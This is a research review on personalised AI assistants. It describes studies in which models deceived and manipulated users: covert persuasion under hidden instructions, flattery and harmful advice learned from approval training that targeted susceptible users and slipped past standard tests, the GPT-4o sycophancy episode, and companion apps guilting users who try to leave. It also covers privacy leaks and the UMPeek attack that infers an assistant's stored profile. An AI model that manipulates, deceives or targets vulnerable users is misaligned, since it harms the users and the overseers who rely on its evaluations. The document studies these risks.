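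After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the drop. This does not affect the 1.42-point difference before disclosure, which compares two conversations whose order varied between people. But with only 24 participants, all recruited through a university, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

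### Five days of personal advice

Most of these experiments involve a single encounter about politics or charity. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied only personalisation, in conversations closer to everyday use. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot started afresh each time, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

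People noticed the personalisation, but it changed little. Whichever version they had, they felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. In a final task, the chatbot suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither form of personalisation led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions.

People with the memory version accepted about half a suggestion more, on average, when the suggestions were plausible (P = 0.027). The researchers had not planned this analysis and did not correct it for the many others they ran, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it could be a benefit, since the suggestions were good.

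After the first day, people with either personalised version said they were less likely to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory version had no memories, only the instructions to personalise, so the instructions may have put people off in both groups.

The results of this study suggest that people don't quickly become gullible when a chatbot remembers them. But the chatbot was not used to persuade anyone of anything in particular, so the study can't show what happens when someone uses those memories against them.

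### Eight weeks of covert argument

In real life, an assistant must find an occasion to persuade. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a full assistant to test whether it could persuade people without their noticing. It had web search, file uploads and voice, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and asked those who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant.

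After 3,160 people had used an assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers divided them at random into three groups. The first group kept the unmodified assistant for eight weeks. The second group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. The third group also used the unmodified assistant, but at the end each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot.

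The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs, money or AI. They paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of those with the covert assistant had encountered the subject. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert assistant group had encountered the subject at least once, and the assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

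Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point for covert argument, which was not statistically significant, and 21 percentage points for the open conversation.

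Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert assistant raised the share of people who heard its side of the argument by 51 percentage points. The effect on those it actually reached was therefore about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. They contained a typical 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

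The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If the 0.36 effect faded at the same rate, about 0.14 would remain, still four times the covert effect.

Hidden bias can persuade people when the conversation is already about the relevant subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers had paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to favour it. Participants' attitudes towards social media became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations and were still 0.10 higher three weeks later.

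Some people noticed the covert arguments. Compared with people who had only the unmodified assistant, they rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they did not use it less during the study. Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this would risk losing customers, and that outside auditors could detect the pattern by comparing answers to the same questions.

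The study could overstate or understate how persuasive an assistant can be. Payments and suggested topics created more opportunities for persuasion than normal use would, and opinions on a familiar, divisive issue would probably be harder to change. But participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive information, and the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could train the model itself to persuade.

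The 0.034 also does not measure the added effect of personal data, because the researchers did not vary personalisation by itself. All three groups used the same platform, with the same access to their preferences. The assistant also did not select lonely, indebted or otherwise vulnerable people and adapt its approach to them. It argued about a public policy, not about personal decisions such as whether to take out a loan, stop a medicine or leave a partner.

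### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured both what Gemini 3 Pro wrote and what people did afterwards, because a sound argument and a false threat may influence someone equally. The model discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with people in the UK, the US and India. In one condition, the researchers gave it a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

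An automated judge looked for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal.

Whether the additional manipulation changed more minds depended on the subject. On public policy, both versions of the AI did better than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. Both also led more people to stake bonus money on their investment choice. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version did. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US.

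These experiments come closest to measuring manipulation in personal decisions, but the supplements were fictitious and people risked only small bonuses. The researchers also did not vary what the model knew about the person, and none of the experiments that did vary personal data counted manipulative tactics. None of these studies therefore tested whether a profile makes manipulation more common or more effective.

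### Reasons for doubt

Larger and more precise comparisons have found smaller added effects from personal knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues' interval rules out an average gain above about two-thirds of a point for the data and issues they tested, and the corrected result from the GPT-4 debates no longer contradicts their finding. If most of the persuasive effect comes from general facts, a propagandist without any profiles would be only slightly less persuasive.

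Using a profile also has drawbacks for the persuader. The profile can be wrong, as Dash and colleagues found for some of ChatGPT's saved memories, and the donation posts show that a poorly matched appeal can work less well than one that isn't matched at all. A very personal appeal may also make people wonder how the sender knew so much about them. Outside an experiment, they can then close the chat, whereas paid participants mostly stay to the end.

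### Reasons for concern

These experiments used little personal data compared with what an assistant may hold. Two years of private conversation might reveal what someone is afraid of or whom they trust, which age, party and a rating out of 100 do not. Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from the data they had, but their result can't be confidently extended to other kinds of data.

Personal decisions also remove the main obstacle in the eight-week experiment, which was the need to change the subject. Ana may never mention basic income, but she asks about her budget every month. Those conversations would give an assistant openings to steer her towards a particular lender, perhaps because the assistant's provider sells advertising. It would also need to succeed only once, because she would still be bound by the loan agreement after her opinion of the lender had faded.

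Finally, a profile can help a persuader decide whom to approach and when. The experiments don't test this use, because they assign people to conditions at random and report the average effect. That average can be near zero even if a few people are strongly affected. Someone with access to many profiles could target only those people, and training a model on user approval can teach it to do something similar without anyone intending it.

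## How training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation

When Ana clicks thumbs-up under one of her assistant's replies, her click can count towards the score used in reinforcement learning. The developers want replies that deserve approval, but the score reflects only the click. A reply that gets a thumbs-up by flattering Ana therefore scores as high as one that gets it by helping her.

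### A worked example

Suppose an honest reply earns approval 70% of the time from every user. A flattering reply earns it 95% of the time from the 2% of users who are susceptible to flattery, but 60% of the time from the rest, who find it insincere.

| What the model does | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 70% | 70.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 95% | 60.7% |
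| Flatters only the susceptible 2% | 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% | 70.5% |

Honesty gets the model the highest score only if it can't tell users apart. If it can, it scores higher by treating the 2% of users differently, so training rewards it for telling users apart.

The model doesn't have to be certain who is susceptible. If p is the probability that a particular user is, flattery pays when

0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.70,

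which means p > 2/7, or about 29%. For a user the model knows nothing about, p is 2%. A line in a written profile saying that someone always follows the assistant's advice could push p past 29%. Some of the people above that threshold would not be susceptible at all, and the model would flatter them too.

An average gain of half a point may seem too small to influence training. But the algorithm responds to the score of each reply, not just to the average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on a reward changes a model's behaviour for each prompt, which can include the conversation so far. For weak training and replies that either flatter or don't, their result simplifies to

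change in flattery rate ≈ β × f(1 − f) × (R₁ − R₀).

Here β is the strength of the training, f is how often the model already flatters in that situation, and R₁ and R₀ are the average rewards for flattering and honest replies. With the approval rates above as rewards, R₁ − R₀ is +0.25 for susceptible users and −0.10 for everyone else, so the same training increases flattery for the first group and reduces it for the second. If f is zero, nothing changes, because the algorithm has no flattering replies to reinforce. The formula assumes that the model can adjust its behaviour for each prompt separately. A real model generalises from one user to another, so it needs a cue that distinguishes the two groups to treat them differently.

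### Learning to target 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce this strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four simulated settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
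|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not mentioning the failure | Claim the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking | The user trying it, since the simulation made it go well | Leave out the risks |
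| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

Language models played the users and rated the conversations on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having a thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these conversations using KTO, a method for training on examples individually labelled good or bad, and had the updated model hold new conversations. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

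When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model began producing them within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considers selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and advises watching the inventory closely.

Not everyone would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the harmful-habit setting with a population in which only some users were susceptible. The model received a profile of each user, labelled as the AI's memory, which included their age, job, history and character traits. The susceptible users' traits suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' traits suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the vast majority of users appropriate advice.

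The word "gullible" is an unusually clear clue, so the researchers also tested other cues, this time with half the users susceptible. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned that users who liked red would reward harmful replies and users who liked blue would not, and it learned this faster than it had learned to use the original traits. The researchers suggest the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Removing sensitive facts from a profile might not prevent targeting, because a harmless detail can serve as the cue if it correlates with susceptibility. Few real details would correlate as perfectly as the colours did.

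The model could also target susceptible users without a profile. When both groups began with identical messages, it had to distinguish them by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. The errors fit the arithmetic above. When half the users are susceptible, p starts at 50%, so harmful replies can have a higher expected reward even before the model has any evidence about the user.

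### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler deception. In the harmful-habit and political settings, it removed many of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

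Standard tests mostly missed the behaviour. The researchers ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. Adding safety training improved some scores even though the model still encouraged harmful habits. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour, and anyone reading a random sample of conversations would seldom see one with a susceptible user.

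The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes alongside a plan to manipulate them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. An overseer who read it would also often find a justification for the advice, with no admission that the advice was harmful.

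### What the simulation can't show

Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many real people would reward such replies. Some settings were also artificial, with a booking tool that always failed and risky choices that turned out well. The 2% result comes from only one of the four settings. User approval was also the only reward in the main experiments, whereas companies usually combine several reward signals.

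The size of the model is a less serious limitation. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But even those are small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at spotting susceptible users, but its safety training might be harder to undo.

The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on one or two steps. The results therefore provide little evidence about manipulation that develops over months.

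### Feedback from real users

Later studies have tested parts of this argument with real feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on whether users reacted to a message with a heart. About one message in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on the heart score received 28% more hearts than the version trained without it.

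Part of the gain came from the chatbot unintentionally learning to say goodbye more often, since people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving. Its helpfulness score also fell by 16%.

Training on real users' approval can therefore distort a model's behaviour even when developers also reward helpfulness and safety. But repeated goodbyes are hardly manipulation, and Han and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently. The chatbot had the information to do so, because the reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users are likely to reveal a lot about themselves.

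Another Meta team decided not to train directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the team developed to increase engagement. The team found that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model could earn a high score by flattering users. They therefore used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples.

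The team also learned to distrust very high scores from their reward model. It scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. They now try to keep that first figure below 65%. This protects against replies that score well without pleasing real users, but it wouldn't stop the strategy in the worked example, because flattering the susceptible 2% actually raises approval.

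Preference training can also favour agreement without any targeting. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief or challenges a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several drafts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

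Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the problem gets worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they are more likely to share the mistaken belief. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. Williams and colleagues add that a model can exploit the weaknesses of individual users, whereas it usually has no information about a paid rater and can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common.

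*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on each person's own preferences, but concedes that such a system could gradually shift what people want in commercially useful directions. If it did, rising approval would no longer show that the system was serving its users' original preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

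The best-known case outside the laboratory began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

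The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Memory may also have played a part. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests with stored profiles, sycophancy increased greatly in several models.

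OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

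This episode supports the claim that user approval can pull a model away from users' interests, but OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects. The episode also doesn't show targeting, because the update made the model noticeably more agreeable in general. That is why the problem became clear within days. If the model had changed its behaviour only towards a small minority of users, the company's overall figures would probably have looked fine for longer.

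### Exploiting a weakness on instruction

Recent models can tailor their tactics to a user's circumstances when given a reason to. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models play customer service assistants, each with a hidden instruction to promote the option it would normally advise against. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the instruction, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

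Fourteen of the models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The researchers compared each message with a nearly identical one in which the customer was calm or had plenty of money. Across the nine open models, the instruction increased the share of exploitative replies by 6.7 percentage points more for distressed customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. The models were less likely to exploit customers who admitted knowing little about the subject than those who claimed to know a lot, and having nobody to talk to made no difference.

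The models got the hidden goal from an instruction, so these results show what they can do, not what training on approval would teach them. The results still make it harder to dismiss the 2024 experiment as a quirk of one small model. But not every capable model behaves this way. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

### When users of companion apps say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, usually earn more when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o posed as a user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for tactics such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions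 of physically holding the user back.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave without such tactics.

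The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a similar bot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages. When the bot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent an average of 3.60. All five tactics kept people chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A reward based on message counts would still score the bot's replies as successes.

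The audit doesn't show where the apps' tactics came from. Training on engagement could have produced them, but so could a developer's instructions, the way someone wrote a character, or romantic fiction in the training data. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges with a new user, so they seem to be default behaviour rather than a response to a particular person's weaknesses.

The tactics may also drive customers away. In another experiment, people who received manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the bot sounded needy or controlling. A company that measured only the length of each chat would miss this, and training on that measure would keep rewarding the tactics.

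## How personal information leaks from a personalised assistant

An assistant that writes letters, answers messages and books tables for its user passes information to landlords, employers and restaurants. Most of this sharing is necessary, but it becomes a leak when it breaks the norms of the setting where the user gave the information, as when the assistant mentions Ana's diabetes in a letter to her landlord. This can happen without anyone breaking into her account. The assistant may state the fact, or an outsider may work it out from what the assistant does.

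### Telling the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models select the details that belong in a message. The researchers invented ten people and drew three life events for each from a prepared list, such as a promotion or a partner's infidelity. A language model then described how each event affected the person's finances, health, housing and other parts of life, producing an average of 147 details per profile. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord.

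People disagree about what is private, so the researchers had GPT-5 label each detail for each task as three different personas. One distrusts organisations that ask for personal data, one weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and one is mostly unconcerned. The researchers scored a detail only if all three personas gave it the same label, which limits the test to fairly clear cases. The average task had about 7 scored details that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. The labels come from one model playing all three personas rather than from a survey of real people.

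Each model received a whole profile and wrote every message five times.

| Model | Private details leaked at least once | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 25% for GPT-5 is the share of details it should sometimes have withheld that appeared in the wrong message at least once, across about 46 tasks and five versions of each. It is not the share of messages that contained a leak. The figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, and it rose to 25.1% when GPT-5 wrote each message five times.

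Small risks add up in this way. If a detail has the same probability p of leaking in every message, the probability that it leaks at least once in n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each message independently has a 0.25% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 40 messages and 39% after 200. GPT-5's leak rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some details leaked repeatedly while others never did. A user who checks one letter and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about the next 39.

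Some of the leaks were serious. In a message about a lease, the model told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and in a message to a human resources department, it included a divorce case number. More often, the model kept to the relevant subject but included details the recipient didn't need. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial details but also leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones.

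Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, found that agents in systems shared by several coworkers also passed on private information more often when it looked relevant to the task. Scheduling a meeting, for example, requires knowing that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they are seeing a doctor.

GPT-5 leaked less when instructed to share less, but its messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. Reasoning before writing worked better for a Qwen-3 model, cutting leaks with almost no loss of necessary details. Adding more private memories to the profiles steadily increased GPT-5's leaks without making its messages any more complete, so the risk probably grows as an assistant stores more about its user.

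The standard prompt may have raised the rates by telling models to take the memories into account and by supplying the whole profile. A product that retrieves only a few entries gives the model less to leak. However, the automated judge missed hints because it counted only details that a message stated in full. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The problem also appears in *CI-Work*, where Fu, Qin and colleagues report violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% for agents in simulated workplaces.

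*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested a commercial assistant, Gemini, by filling its memory with 83 personal details about invented people and then having it send emails. The researchers counted a leak only if a detail appeared in the email but not in the current conversation, so it must have come from memory. Gemini leaked the tested detail 31.9% of the time, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and an immigration status. It protected identifiers such as passport numbers much better. The researchers chose prompts that might draw the information out, so the experiment shows that such leaks are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary emails.

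### Harmless training that weakens discretion

Developers often fine-tune a general model for a particular job by training it further on examples. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning can damage a model's judgement about privacy even when the examples contain nothing improper.

Researchers created 3,000 office requests with two equally useful replies to each. In one reply, the assistant asked the user's permission before looking in emails or files. In the other, it used whatever was relevant without asking, which is acceptable behaviour for a personal assistant. They then fine-tuned copies of the same models on each set of replies and tested them on unrelated situations.

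Models fine-tuned to go ahead without asking lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy on PrivacyLens, a test of 493 situations in which an agent must decide what to share. On CIMemories, they lost about 15%. Models fine-tuned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the larger losses. The models that learned to go ahead seem to have picked up a general habit of using any information they could access, even where they shouldn't.

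Fine-tuning on existing datasets had a similar but smaller effect. Conversations about emotional situations reduced two models' PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and customer support conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%. School maths problems made almost no difference. The models trained on emotional and customer support conversations still scored within 2% of their original results on a test of harmful agent tasks, so a developer who ran only standard safety tests would miss the change.

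The study used a small open model from Meta and older OpenAI models that outside developers can fine-tune. It doesn't show that any company has damaged its own assistant in this way, but the developer of a personal assistant might want to train it on warm, attentive conversation.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

A filter that checks each memory for sensitive content can miss a sensitive fact that isn't in any single memory. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment and, in another conversation, mentions the code for booking it. Later, a public directory shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three records reveal that the user will attend counselling at that clinic on that date. If the user then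 asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

The researchers built a test called MemJoin from 288 invented cases of this kind. Other language models checked that the full history revealed the sensitive fact and that no single conversation did. Six memory systems processed each history, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, used the resulting memories to do an ordinary task. The researchers instructed the model not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need.

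A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three replies stated the whole fact, including the service, the place and the date, and linked it to the right person. Disclosure occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the original conversations instead, and zero when it received no history.

Memory systems led to fewer disclosures than complete transcripts did, but partly because they had lost information. With one system, all three pieces of information reached the model only 60% of the time. Each system also led to between 1 and 15 new disclosures, in cases where the model had not disclosed the information when given the full conversations.

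To find out what the model needed to connect the facts, the researchers removed the names and reference codes that tied the records to the same person. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date all remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. The links between records therefore matter as well as their contents. This makes it difficult to judge a memory's sensitivity when the assistant saves it, because the other records needed to reveal something private may not exist yet.

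The simplest ways to prevent disclosure made the assistant less useful. With the memory system that had disclosed the most, masking personal details eliminated disclosure but cut the share of tasks completed from 20.2% to 5.2%. Giving the model only the top search result also eliminated disclosure, but cut completion to 13.2%. A filter that checked finished replies against a description of what each task allowed eliminated disclosure and raised completion to 27.8%. But most of that rise came from tasks that counted as successful only if the reply left out private information. A real assistant would also first have to work out what each task allows.

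The small model completed only about 20% of these tasks even without a safeguard. Larger models completed more in some settings, but all seven models tested still disclosed some personal information. The cases are synthetic and language models judged the replies, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real histories contain such combinations.

### Why personalisation reveals information

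In all the leaks so far, the assistant stated the private fact. An outsider can also learn from an assistant that never states it, because personalisation makes some outputs more likely for one user than for another. In the earlier notation, the agent produces output o for request q with probability p(o | q, C), where C is the information about the user that bears on the request. Someone who sees o can use it to compare two possible profiles, C₁ and C₂:

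odds after seeing o = odds before × p(o | q, C₁) / p(o | q, C₂).

Suppose an agent picks a vegetarian restaurant 80% of the time for users with a vegetarian diet on record and 20% of the time for everyone else. A vegetarian booking is then four times as likely for a user with that diet on record. If one user in ten is vegetarian, the odds that a given user is vegetarian start at 1 to 9. One vegetarian booking raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. A second independent vegetarian booking raises the probability to 64%, and a third to 88%.

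The fraction equals 1 for every possible output only if the two profiles lead to the same behaviour. In that case the outsider learns nothing, but the agent isn't using the diet to help the user either. So any profile that changes the agent's behaviour reveals something about itself to whoever sees that behaviour. Encrypting the stored records or turning them into numbers doesn't prevent this, because the outsider never needs to read them.

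How much a user's profile reveals depends on how much it changes what the assistant does and on who can see the result. If only the user reads a tailored explanation, outsiders learn nothing from it, but they might learn something from an email, a booking or a message to another company's agent.

### Traces of facts the assistant never states

An assistant's memories can affect features of its replies that a reader would hardly notice, such as length or formatting. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features could reveal what an assistant remembers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 varying selections of 15 memories from a CIMemories profile and had it write routine messages. They then trained a small language model on those messages to guess whether a particular memory had been in the context window.

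The trained model detected 63.8% of the memories that were present, but it also wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. The researchers measure its advantage over guessing as the difference between these rates, 0.319. A judge that looked only for memories stated in the text had an advantage of 0.058.

Those two numbers exaggerate how much better the trained model was at detecting memories, because the judge had a much lower false alarm rate, only 2.4%. At that rate, the trained model detected 14.0% of the memories and the judge 8.2%. So there is a detectable trace beyond the stated facts, but it is too weak to support a confident conclusion about one person from one message. The experiment also covered only one invented user and tested only whether a memory was present, not whether an outsider could reconstruct its contents.

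The effect was much stronger when the researchers told models to keep a specific number secret. They gave eight commercial models requests unrelated to the number and trained decoders to guess it from the replies. In the best case for the attacker, the decoders recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. The replies from two other models leaked no measurable information about secrets of four digits or more.

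Fairoze and colleagues propose that the models give the number away by avoiding it. If a model picks two-digit numbers evenly, 47 should come up about 1% of the time. A model that is guarding the number 47 may never write it, even in a list that has nothing to do with the secret. With enough replies, its absence becomes noticeable. They define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(chance),

where P(secret) is how often the model writes the protected number and P(chance) is how often it would come up at random. A model that never writes the number scores 1, and one that treats it like any other scores 0. Models that scored higher generally leaked more, although this mainly reflects the gap between the models that leaked and those that didn't.

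Stronger warnings could backfire. When Opus had a one-line instruction to protect the number, the decoder did no better than the 10% expected by chance, but under a long, emphatic confidentiality policy it identified 64% of digits correctly.

Assistants leaked the most when asked for numbers and almost nothing when given open-ended requests, so they are unlikely to reveal a PIN in an ordinary letter. Avoidance may not explain the results for memories either, because the assistants in that experiment were not told to protect any particular fact.

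### Inferring the profile from an agent's choices

An agent's decisions are easier to interpret than its style. In the UMPeek attack by Li and colleagues, the attacker is an outsider the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. The attacker has no access to the user's account or stored records, and cannot change the agent's instructions or ask what it remembers. The attacker can only send ordinary requests and observe the agent's replies and visible actions.

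Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent favours vegetarian places. The reason may be the neighbourhood rather than the user. Repeating the request shows whether the choice was a fluke, but not whether the neighbourhood explains it. Asking the agent to arrange catering is more informative because the setting is different. If the agent again chooses vegetarian food, a vegetarian diet becomes the better explanation. If it orders meat when the request left the food open, that is evidence against a vegetarian diet. UMPeek accepts a conclusion only if visible choices support it and none contradicts it.

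The researchers tested this on 16,323 interactions with each of three memory systems, allowing up to 16 follow-up requests. They scored the conclusions with F1, which is 1 when an attack recovers every listed fact about the user and adds nothing false:

F1 = 2 × correct conclusions / (conclusions drawn + facts to find).

UMPeek averaged 0.619. The highest score among seven existing attacks was 0.100, reached by two methods that infer personal attributes from text. Those two are the fairer comparison, because several of the others try to extract stored text or hidden instructions, which they could not access in this test.

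UMPeek succeeded mostly because it chose each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller set of interactions, it scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

UMPeek also worked on third-party memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests per fact, it averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. However, the researchers tested only 20 facts per service, all of which they had confirmed were in memory, and on Google's service the margins of error overlapped. In practice, a restaurant that asked a customer's agent to arrange catering might also arouse suspicion, while a travel company or a colleague would have more natural reasons to make varied requests.

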